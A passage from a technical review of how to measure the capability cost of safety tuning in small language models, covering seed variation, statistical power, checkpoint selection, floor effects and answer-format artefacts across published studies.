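In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1B-parameter models that differed in their initial parameters and ten that differed in the order of the training data. They found that they could gauge the resulting variation in scores without this retraining, by measuring how much scores moved between checkpoints near the end of a single run. Benchmarks whose scores moved more between checkpoints also tended to vary more with the initial seed (R² = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship) and with data order (R² = 0.86).

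They therefore define noise as the standard deviation over the last few checkpoints, divided by the average score. Signal is the largest difference between any two models in a comparison group, also divided by the average score:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{\text{SD(final checkpoints)}\,/\,\text{mean(final checkpoints)}}$$

Here $m_j$ and $m_k$ are the final scores of two models and $\bar m$ is the average for the group. At 1.5B, with noise measured on the small OLMo 2 model, the ratio was 40 for HellaSwag, 15 for MMLU, 9 for ARC-Challenge and 4 for GSM8K. These ratios measure how well a benchmark separates models that different developers trained with similar amounts of computing. The signal in a before-and-after comparison is much smaller, so a ratio of 40 doesn't mean HellaSwag could detect a loss of half a point.

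On ARC-Challenge, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a 1B training run spanned 1.7 points. Comparing the best of these checkpoints with the worst would show a larger apparent loss than the invented model's 1.4 points. Averaging scores over several late checkpoints reduces this noise without extra training.

Heineman and colleagues also replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the text of the correct answer is under the model. For 1B models, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio on ARC-Challenge from 6.6 to 44.8. Bits per byte works well for comparing pretrained models, but it could mislead in a study of safety tuning, which may make short answers less probable without removing any knowledge.

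### One recipe, three seeds

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos reported much larger variation in fine-tuning. They had been training models to reason in Greek and comparing training recipes by their scores on a 1,000-question test. They then ran one recipe three times, changing only the seed, which set the adapters' starting values and the order of the data.

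| Seed | Average score | Logic score | No answer in the requested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions. One concerned choosing training examples with better-structured reasoning. A model trained on those examples scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

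With seed 43, the model's logic score fell by about 20 points. Much of this drop may be measurement error rather than lost ability, because the model failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of the questions. In one arm of the study, changing the seed cut the share of true statements the model labelled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two labels stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift towards answering "unknown". A new seed can therefore cause the kinds of error that an evaluator might otherwise blame on safety tuning.

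The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it well, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the scores are almost identical, so the spread may reflect an occasional failed run rather than steady variation.

This experiment also isn't evidence about small models. Its model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 36 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. It is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The study's other models have 21 to 32 billion parameters and use about 3.6 billion per token. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether the mixture-of-experts design makes seed variation larger than in an ordinary model.

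### Whether small models vary more

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) provides the closest evidence for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Li trained Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic with several methods. At 1.5B, with three seeds per method, the standard deviation on GSM8K was 0.59 points for SFT and 0.61 for DPO, and it ranged from 0.22 to 1.78 across all six methods.

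At 3B, DPO scored 16.45% with one seed and 12.43% with another. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 and suggests that training may become less stable at that size. The usual sample formula, which matches Li's 1.5B figures where individual scores are available, gives 2.84. Two runs are hardly enough to estimate a standard deviation, and the 95% interval for this one extends from 1.3 to about 90 points. The 3B scores also depended heavily on answer format. Before DPO, the model scored 62.9% when the scoring program searched flexibly for the number, but 10.7% when it required a set format.

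Li's study also shows how a bug can hide seed variation. The training code didn't pass the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so that component always used seed 0, and DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% three times. Li found the bug and retrained the 1.5B models, but many results at other sizes still show a spread of ±0.0 because the same run was repeated. Researchers can catch this bug by checking that different seeds produce different parameters.

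Other studies allow a rough comparison across model sizes. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E2B, a model with about 2 billion "effective" parameters, on its own outputs with three seeds. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) fine-tuned larger Qwen3 models three times each. The Qwen3 figures below come from that paper's baseline, which replaced text with random numbers.

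| Model | MMLU, spread between runs | GSM8K, spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, six methods | – | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, direct answers | 0.8 | – |
| Gemma 4 E2B, reasoning first | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The small models often varied more, but this is weak evidence that size was the reason. The small and large models were trained differently, and the larger models' GSM8K scores were close to 90%, which leaves less room for variation. With three runs, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the estimate. On MMLU, the same small model varied by 0.8 points when it answered directly and by 0.1 when it reasoned first.

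Heineman and colleagues used one method to measure noise in OLMo 2 models of several sizes, but they measured variation between checkpoints rather than seeds. Relative noise (noise divided by the average score) on GSM8K fell steadily from 0.153 at 1.5B to 0.024 at 32B. The division exaggerates the difference between sizes, because a relative noise of 0.153 is only 0.8 points for a model that scores 5%, while 0.024 is 1.9 points for one that scores 80%. On MMLU, relative noise was lower at 1.5B (0.010) than at 7B (0.023). It is plausible but unproven that small models vary more from seed to seed.

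Most of these spreads come from tests close to what the training was meant to improve, while an alignment tax usually concerns tests that the tuning didn't target. Li also measured the 1.5B models on ARC-Challenge. Across the six training methods, their scores differed from the starting model's by −0.68 to +0.26 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Some of these runs may have shared a data order because of the seed fault, so the true spread could be larger. Still, the result suggests that light tuning can leave scores on other tests fairly stable.

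### How many training runs a study needs

Suppose researchers tune one fixed base model $n$ times with different seeds. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores between runs. The average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. As with the limited set of questions, a true loss of size $\Delta$ must be 3.24 standard errors for the study to detect it 90% of the time:

$$\Delta = (1.96 + 1.28)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

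If researchers retrain both sides, for instance to compare safety tuning with ordinary instruction tuning, both averages vary. The variance of their difference is twice as large, so each side needs twice as many runs:

$$n_{\text{per side}} \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For one fixed base model, the number of tuned runs is:

| Spread between runs ($\sigma$) | To detect a 1-point loss | 2-point loss | 3-point loss |
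|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 points | 42 | 11 | 5 |
| 4.4 points | 204 | 51 | 23 |

The small seed counts are too low because they are calculated as if $\sigma$ were already known. Researchers who have to estimate it from their own runs need a few more seeds, so the 3 in the first row becomes about 5. They can't estimate $\sigma$ from a single run. An uncertain $\sigma$ can also make it almost impossible to plan how many seeds to use. Using the second formula, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per side to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, but the two ends of their interval for $\sigma$ give 3 and more than 400.

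More runs reduce only the seed variation. If $s$ is the standard error from the limited set of questions, the total error is at most about

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

On ARC-Challenge, $s$ is about 0.9 points if 10% of answers switch between right and wrong. Averaging runs with different seeds lowers $s$ a little because some of those switches vary by seed, but it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions.

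A very large test doesn't make up for a single training run. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and scored how closely their output matched reference texts. Llama 3.1 8B was significantly better than Llama 3.2 3B when the comparison accounted only for variation between test items. When it also accounted for variation between seeds, the difference on the main overlap score was no longer significant.

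The safety-tuning method in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) lowered MMLU scores by 1.77 points in Gemma 2 2B and 3.15 points in Llama 3.2 3B. If 10% of answers switched between right and wrong, these drops are about 7 and 12 standard errors, so the choice of questions can't explain them. If scores also vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as Gemma 4 E2B's did, the drops are 2.2 and 3.9 standard deviations. The Llama drop would then be much harder to attribute to an unlucky seed than the Gemma drop, although a change in how the model uses answer letters could still have caused it. ARC-Challenge scores changed by 0.00 and +0.60 points, well within sampling error.

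### Choosing the best run, checkpoint or test

The calculations so far assume that researchers report every run. If they train several seeds and keep only the one with the highest score, they will tend to understate the loss. For normally distributed scores, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. If tuning lowers the true mean score by 1 point and the standard deviation is also 1 point, the best of five runs will on average show a small gain.

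Choosing the base checkpoint by its score tends to inflate the estimated alignment tax. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest ARC-Challenge score is partly selecting for luck. Further training will probably remove some of that luck, which lowers the score even if the model forgets nothing.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents tried to improve Qwen3 4B, shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. These are the averages over three seeds for one of the agents, Claude Code:

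| Test area | Before training | Final checkpoint | Checkpoint chosen by a separate measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.3 | 58.7 | 61.0 |
| Science | 31.9 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| Finance | 24.5 | 22.7 | 24.5 |

In science, the final checkpoints show a loss of 1.8 points, while the selected checkpoints show a gain of 1.4. Selecting a checkpoint is legitimate if developers will choose the model they release the same way, and if they report results on different questions from the ones used for selection. The estimate then describes the whole procedure, including the selection.

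Discarding failed runs also changes what is being estimated. One of the Qwen2.5 3B runs in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* diverged, meaning its training broke down. A developer would probably notice such a failure and start again, so it makes sense to report results with and without that run. Discarding a run only because its benchmark score was low makes much less sense.

Testing a model on many benchmarks creates false losses even when researchers report every run. Suppose tuning has no effect on any of ten independent tests. At the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and the chance of at least one significant loss is 22%. MMLU has 57 subjects, so testing each one separately would show about three significant changes by chance.

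The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers a less strict alternative called Holm's procedure. With ten tests, it compares the smallest p-value (how often chance alone would produce a change at least that large) with 0.5%, the next smallest with 5%/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The library applies the correction to every comparison, so researchers can't avoid it by reporting only the interesting ones.

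Correcting for multiple tests makes real losses harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, a study designed for 90% power has only about 67%. In one of Li's comparisons, ORPO, a variant of preference training, beat DPO by 4.1 points on GSM8K over five seeds. The p-value of 0.013 would normally count as significant, but the result was not significant after correction for 19 comparisons. Li concludes that no variant beats DPO, although so few runs could easily have missed a real advantage of several points. Researchers measuring an alignment tax can keep more power by naming one or two main tests before training and treating the rest as exploratory.

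### The invented model's three drops

The invented 1.5B model had one tuning run and three measured changes. If 10% of marks changed on each test, the limited set of questions alone gives these intervals:

| Test | Change | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letter format | −1.5 | 0.27 | −2.0 to −1.0 |
| MMLU, cloze format | −0.2 | 0.27 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze format | −1.4 | 0.92 | −3.2 to +0.4 |

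The choice of questions can't explain the letter-format drop, because the standard error would be only about 0.5 points even if the answers before and after tuning were completely unrelated. But the drop might not appear with another seed. If the spread between runs were 0.8 points, as it was for Gemma 4 E2B, the interval would widen to about −3.2 to +0.2. The developers would need three tuned runs to detect a 1.5-point drop reliably if they knew that spread, and five or six if they had to estimate it. Even a consistent drop would only show that tuning lowers letter scores, which could happen without any forgetting.

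On ARC-Challenge, the interval includes both no loss and a loss of 3 points, and further tuning runs would do little to narrow it. The developers would need about 5,400 questions of the same kind to detect a loss of 1.4 points reliably, but ARC-Challenge has 1,172.

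## Do small models really pay more? The published measurements

Studies of real small models often report only one tuned model and one score per test, which is all the developers of the invented 1.5B model had. Even so, many people believe that the alignment tax is higher for small models than for large ones. This belief comes largely from two papers that the AI company Anthropic published in 2021 and 2022, before researchers had measured most of the effects described so far.

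### A prompt that hurt small models

Askell and colleagues tested language models with 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. To make the models act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the researchers put a 4,600-word prompt in front of each task, containing 14 invented conversations in which the assistant was always polite and accurate. They used two tests of writing short programs, HumanEval and an adapted form of QuixBugs, on versions of the models with extra training on Python code. With the prompt, the smaller models did significantly worse, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better.

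Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the small models. The drop matters to anyone who uses a small model with such a prompt, but forgetting can't explain it, because a prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged. The prompt also presented each problem as part of a conversation between a human and an assistant, so some of the drop may resemble the effect of using a chat template on only one side of a comparison. Guessing isn't a plausible cause, since a guessed program almost never works.

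The same paper also tests context distillation, which does involve training: the model learns to behave without the prompt as it would with it. Both context distillation and the prompt itself slightly lowered scores on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word. Neither loss depended much on model size, so small models did not lose noticeably more than large ones even where training could have caused forgetting.

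### "Severe" taxes after RLHF

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, again from 13M to 52B. They describe the alignment taxes of the smaller models as "severe". The 13B and 52B models scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no solved examples, and about the same when it contained a few. Their main graph shows the average accuracy on seven tests:

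| Test | Form of the question | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Lettered options in the prompt | 25% |
| ARC-Easy | Lettered options in the prompt | about 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Lettered options in the prompt | about 25% |
| OpenBookQA | Lettered options in the prompt | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Four continuations, scored separately | 25% |
| LAMBADA | Missing last word | about 0% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia question, free answer | about 0% |

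Bai and colleagues present these results as graphs and do not quantify "severe". The captions do not mention error bars or repeated training runs, although the paper gives error bars over repeated runs for a separate experiment on detecting harmful requests.

A model that guessed on the first five tests and scored zero on the other two would average 17.9%. If a small model started near the guessing level on those five, RLHF could hardly lower its scores there. Its LAMBADA and TriviaQA scores would then have to fall by a combined 21 points to lower the seven-test average by 3 points. The floor effect therefore can't have created the reported tax and may have made it look smaller. The limited number of questions is also a poor explanation for a severe loss. If 10% of answers on each test switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the average would be only about 0.3 points.

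The question format could have played a larger part. Bai and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. They used the same format before and after RLHF, so the format alone can't produce a loss. But RLHF may have made the small models worse at handling lettered options, which they already handled poorly, while helping the large models understand the task. That would fit the large models' results, since their gains disappeared when the prompt included solved examples. TriviaQA, which requires a model to recall a fact without seeing any options, was also the only test on which the large models didn't gain. However, they did gain on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which have no lettered options either, so skill with lettered options can't be the whole explanation.

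The training also put small models at a disadvantage. Nearly all the human preference data came from conversations with 52B models. Small models write differently, so the reward model scored answers unlike those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the results. They also found small models harder to train stably and stopped some runs early. Capabilities lost this way are real losses, but the cause may be a training recipe built around a 52B model rather than small size itself.

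Bai and colleagues' best evidence for a real loss comes from code. They took models already trained on Python and gave them the usual RLHF, which involved very little code. HumanEval scores fell for small models and rose for larger ones. HumanEval runs each program to check that it works, so neither guessing nor answer letters can explain the drop. But the results leave out the 3B model, closest to the sizes at issue here, because its training was too unstable. RLHF also makes a model's output less varied, so the score can depend on how randomly the model picks its tokens, and they searched for the best settings only at 52B. At that size, prompting the untuned code model worked slightly better than RLHF, so the large model's gain may not reflect new programming ability.

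### The opposite pattern in InstructGPT

In the InstructGPT results described earlier, RLHF alone lowered the 175B model's scores by more points than the 1.3B model's. But a model with a low starting score has fewer points to lose, so dividing each loss by the starting score gives a fairer comparison. For HellaSwag, the right divisor is the starting score's margin above chance.

| Test | Share lost at 1.3B | Share lost at 175B |
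|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18% | 26% |
| DROP | 15% | 21% |
| French to English | 31% | 33% |
| HellaSwag | 7% | 6% |

Even on this basis, the larger model lost more on three of the four tests, and the difference on HellaSwag is negligible.

The two papers may disagree because their training recipes differed. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models on written demonstrations before RLHF, while Bai and colleagues used only context distillation before it. "Small" also covers a wide range of sizes. Four of the seven models in the Anthropic papers have fewer than 1 billion parameters, and only the 2.7B model falls between 1 and 3 billion, so a severe loss at 42M is compatible with a moderate one at 1.3B.

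### A 3B model during training

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) follows one small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, through its training. The researchers first tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They measured the tax from this tuned version, so their estimate excludes anything the model lost during that tuning.

For their main experiments, they then used rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the language model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model scored them. The researchers then trained the language model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The training used the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues.

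As the reward rose, the model's other scores changed. The ranges here are approximate because the results appear as graphs:

| Test area | Measure | Range during training | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) | F1 | 17 to 11 | Fell throughout |
| French-to-English translation | BLEU | 30 to 5 | Fell throughout |
| Common-sense questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA and RACE, a set of reading exams) | % correct | 53.8 to 54.8 | Rose, then fell |

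The common-sense result is weak evidence of any change. Guessing would average about 31% on those four tests. The model scored well above that, but its score moved by only about a point. If 10% of answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the average would be roughly 0.4 points, and a small rise followed by a small fall could easily be chance.

The drop in translation is far too large to be noise. Reading and translation scores also have no guessing floor and don't depend on answer letters. But both measure how closely the output matches a reference text, so they are sensitive to style. If the reference answer is "Paris", a model that writes "Paris" gets an F1 score of 100, while one that writes "The answer is Paris, the capital of France" gets about 29, although both are right. BLEU also falls if the model adds a comment to its translation, or replies to the French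 sentence instead of translating it. The reading score was already only 17 before RLHF, possibly because the model often gave longer answers than the test expected.

Lin and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF method. In failed runs, the model would suddenly refuse to answer or write incomplete sentences. Either behaviour would lower a translation score even if the model hadn't forgotten any French. They ran PPO with three seeds and kept the best model, so the results don't show how much the runs varied. They don't report variation between seeds for their main method either.

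Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best overall trade-off between reward and the other scores. Averaging could reverse either forgetting or a change in answering style, so this result doesn't identify the cause of the lower scores. The 3B experiment also can't show whether a larger model would have lost less under the same training.

### Later measurements

Two of the more recent studies described earlier found MMLU losses of about 1 to 3 points in models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. In one of them, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Qwen2.5-3B lost almost three times as many points with SFT as with DPO, so the training method seemed to matter a good deal even at a fixed model size.

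*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports that the alignment tax tends to be smaller for larger models, with gains on some tests at 70B. The models in that paper were trained to follow complicated instructions rather than to refuse harmful requests. Models above 3B can also perform much worse after training. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), safety tuning lowered a 7B model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the safety data. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training on one set of safety data lowered a 32B model's performance by only about 1%.

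Training settings may explain some of the difference between small and large models. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compares preference-training methods on SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers retuned the settings for these models because the best ones could be very different from those that worked best at 7B and 8B. They measured how often one model's answers beat another's, not lost capability, but a study that reuses 7B settings could still damage a small model more than necessary.

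Answer format can also create an apparent advantage for larger models. In Li's study of arithmetic training, DPO raised the 7B model's score by 8.0 points, and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, raised it by 10.0. The ranking of methods at 3B and below did not predict the ranking at 7B. Li attributes the change mainly to how well the 7B models learned the required answer format, not to better reasoning.

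### Eight training runs of a 4B model

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, provides much stronger evidence on random variation, although the model is slightly larger and the training wasn't about safety. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a form of DPO on 549 pairs of preferred and rejected answers about company filings. Training changed only 0.034% of the parameters. Yuan repeated it with eight seeds and tested each model on three tasks of 160 questions:

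| Task | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extract a company's stock symbol, a section and a date from a text | −0.55 points |
| Write a correctly formatted command for a software tool | −3.52 points |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | −30 points |

Before the main experiment, Yuan set 5 points as the largest change that would count as negligible. The extraction result met that standard, but the command result did not.

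Exact-match scoring would have produced a false loss on the extraction task. Partway through training, accuracy averaged 61.6% with exact matching, but 98.8% when "1" and "Item 1" counted as the same answer.

The 30-point loss is harder to dismiss. Sorting was the worst-affected task with all eight seeds, so an unlucky run can't explain the loss. Many of the preferred answers in training were about 200 words long, while the sorting task required only a category label. Invalid answers increased and then decreased, but valid but wrong labels kept increasing. The model may have become worse at telling the categories apart or become biased toward certain labels. Since Yuan trained only one size of model, the result can't show whether smaller models lose more.

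### Dividing scores by model width

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) argues that the alignment tax in small models disappears after a correction for width, the number of values a model uses to represent each token. Among eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, those with higher HellaSwag scores scored lower on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, with a correlation of −0.989. After Amin divided each score by the ratio of the model's width to the smallest model's width, the correlation became +0.963.

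These models had no safety tuning, so the original correlation doesn't measure an alignment tax as defined here. Dividing by width can also create a misleading positive correlation from almost any pair of scores. The eight Pythia models are 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 4, 5, 8 and 10 times as wide as the smallest. Suppose their scores rise in equal steps from 30% to 65% on one test and fall in equal steps from 30% to 23% on another, giving a correlation of exactly −1. Dividing by relative width leaves the smallest model's scores at 30 and 30 but reduces the largest model's to 6.5 and 2.3. The correlation across all eight models becomes +0.99 because both sets of divided scores now mostly reflect width.

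Amin acknowledges that the division can create a false correlation and offers a separate measurement inside Pythia-1B as support. There, a wider output layer made the model's representations of reasoning and truthfulness more alike. That result may help explain how the model works, but it doesn't measure capability before and after safety tuning.

### Forgetting or measurement error

Small models could plausibly lose more because tuning changes parameters that other skills also depend on, and a small model has fewer to spare. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were much less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones, and they expect this to explain part of their own results. The steady decline that Lin and colleagues found in the 3B model is also consistent with forgetting. Measurement error may have hidden some of the loss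 in small models, because scores near the guessing level can barely fall and practice with a test's format can raise them.

But other things changed along with model size. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, small models had less suitable preference data, less stable training and more trouble with the question format. A change in answering style can also grow as training continues, so a steady decline in scores could come from that change or from forgetting. None of these safety-tuning comparisons reports results from several seeds at each size.

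The evidence that some small models lose real ability is stronger than the evidence that they lose it because they are small. The falls in code and translation scores are hard to explain entirely as measurement error. But a higher tax at small sizes appears mainly in one early set of experiments, which used a recipe better suited to large models, and the InstructGPT results suggest the opposite.

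## Why results from 7B models may mislead about smaller ones

An alignment-tax estimate from a 7B model could be too high or too low for a model of 1 to 3 billion parameters, for reasons that depend on the test as much as on the model. Such estimates are tempting to use because few studies measure the tax in the smaller models.

### Which sizes researchers test

7B models are popular partly because they cost less to train than larger ones. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and didn't have the computing resources to fine-tune anything larger. They trained it on chatbot conversations, with and without the answers in which the assistant declined or held back. The model trained with those answers scored 45.6% on MMLU, and the one trained without them scored 49.3%.

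Later work covers more sizes. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) safety-tuned five reasoning models of 1.5B to 32B parameters, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) made the strength of preference training adjustable. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text of 6.9B models. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared the cost of safety training across six languages.

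The table lists these four studies and six described earlier. MATH500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and AIME 2024 is a contest with 30.

| Study | Sizes tested for a cost | Tests | Answer format | Repeated runs or intervals shown with the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Up to 7B, including 1.5B and 3B | GSM8K, ARC-Challenge | Written on GSM8K | Up to 5 seeds, standard deviations |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5B, 7B, 8B, 14B, 32B | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH500, AIME 2024, HumanEval | Written | None |
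| *Addition by Subtraction* | 2B, 3B, 4B, 8B | Five, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | None |
| Lin and colleagues | 3B in the experiment described earlier | Reading, translation, common sense | Mixed | None for the main method |
| Yuan | 4B | Three business tasks | Written | 8 seeds, margin fixed in advance |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | Seven, including MMLU and GSM8K | Mixed | None |
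| Zhu and colleagues | 7B, 8B | MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA | Mixed | None |
| *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* | 7B, 32B | GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro or AIME 2024 | Written | None |
| *Safety Tax* | 32B | GPQA, MATH500, AIME 2024 | Written | None |
| Yoon and colleagues | 27B, 32B, 70B, 72B | Harmless requests that look harmful | Written, judged in pairs | None |

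Six of the ten papers include a model of about 7B or 8B parameters, but only two test just that size, and four include a model of 1 to 3 billion. So the evidence comes only partly from 7B models. The ten are a sample of the relevant papers, and the counts don't estimate shares of the whole literature.

*Safety Tax*, one of the best-known papers on the subject, used 32B reasoning models rather than 7B ones, and gave them five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, goes from a short, fixed line of thought straight to a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning. s1.1-32B averaged 63.4% on three tests before safety tuning, 32.5% after DirectRefusal and 56.3% after SafeChain. SafeChain also left it less safe than DirectRefusal did, with harmful answers to 30.8% of harmful questions compared with 0.8%. The loss of about 1% mentioned earlier came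 from a different 32B model trained on SafeChain, and it amounts to two GPQA questions. Even among models of the same size, the measured tax ranged from almost nothing to about half the model's score.

### Room to fall

When a small model scores near chance, its score has little room to fall, so an alignment tax measured in points at 7B tends to overstate the drop it will show. This floor effect can make alignment seem to have done the small model little harm.

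The same distortion appears between 7B and 32B. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, the researchers trained s1.1 models of both sizes on DirectRefusal:

| Test | 7B, before → after | 32B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 81.4 → 10.2 | 92.6 → 74.4 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 → 26.6 | 94.1 → 58.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (chance 25%) | 39.9 → 25.8 | 60.1 → 35.4 |

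The 7B model lost far more than the 32B model on the two mathematics tests, where guessing earns almost nothing. On GPQA it seems to have lost less, 14 points against 25, but its final score was near chance and could hardly have fallen further. As a share of the starting margin above chance, the 7B model lost about 95% and the 32B model about 70%. With only 198 questions, the 95% figure could easily be off by 20 points, but the smaller model no longer appears to have lost less.

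### Skill with the answer format

Most recent 7B models can answer multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of an option. If a small model can't, or only learns to during tuning, its scores on these questions can hide a loss that would be visible at 7B, so the alignment tax looks larger in the 7B model.

Even at 7 billion parameters, models don't automatically learn the multiple-choice format. Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in pretraining so that their 6.9B models would know it.

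Written answers avoid the letter problem, but some may again be unreadable. After training on one safety dataset, the s1.1-7B model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, less than half of what random answers would earn. It probably failed to give a scorable answer to many questions. The evaluation allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, and the model may have used them up before answering.

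### The same recipe in a smaller model

A learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and an amount of data chosen for a 7B model may alter a smaller model more strongly. If so, the 7B result understates the smaller model's alignment tax.

The amount and strength of safety training matter at 7B. When researchers increased s1.1-7B's DirectRefusal training examples from 100 to 600, its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Full fine-tuning on the whole set cut its four-test average from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, at a fifth of the learning rate left the average at 58.0%, but the safety score didn't change either, so the training was too weak to have an effect. The researchers then had the model rephrase the safety examples in its own words before training. With QLoRA, this raised the safety score from 38.3% to 98.7% and left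 the reasoning average at 59.2%, with no sign of a tax.

None of those comparisons varies the size of the model. Wang and colleagues did vary it, using one set of 1,000 examples at all five sizes. The average over five tests changed by −1.2 points at 1.5B, −3.0 at 7B, −1.1 at 8B, −1.4 at 14B and +1.3 at 32B. This looks as if 7B is the expensive size, but the individual tests don't support that:

| Test (questions) | Change at 1.5B | Change at 7B |
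|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (about 12,000) | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| MATH500 (500) | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| HumanEval (164) | −0.6 | −5.5 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | −6.7 | −6.7 |

On GPQA, the 1.5B model answered nine more questions correctly than before, and the 7B model answered nine fewer. The 1.5B model had started at 30.8%, barely above guessing. Without GPQA, both models lose about 2.6 points on average, and the difference between the sizes disappears. The AIME losses are two questions each.

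MMLU-Pro is the only large test here, and its results suggest a higher tax in the small model. Wang and colleagues also trained both models on three other sets of safety data. Across all four sets, the MMLU-Pro changes were −1.3, −1.7, −1.7 and −2.4 points at 1.5B, and +0.5, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.9 at 7B. The average change was −1.8 points at 1.5B and −0.6 at 7B, or roughly 7% and 1% of the starting margin above chance. The four results at each size share one starting score, so if the 1.5B model's starting score was too high by chance, all four of its losses would be inflated. A change in how often the 1.5B model finished its answers could also explain the losses. Even so, this is the best evidence in the sample that a 7B result can understate the tax at 1.5B.

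### Single runs at 7B and above

A larger model doesn't remove the need to repeat the training. Two papers in the table trained the same model, s1.1-32B, on DirectRefusal. Their results were close on GPQA, where the score fell by 23.2 points in one and 24.7 in the other, but on MATH500 the losses were 42.8 and 18.2 points. On AIME 2024, the model solved eight fewer problems after safety tuning in one paper and two fewer in the other. Even before safety tuning, it solved 12 of those problems in one paper and 8 in the other. Differences in marking may explain much of this, since one of the evaluations used a language model to judge the answers.

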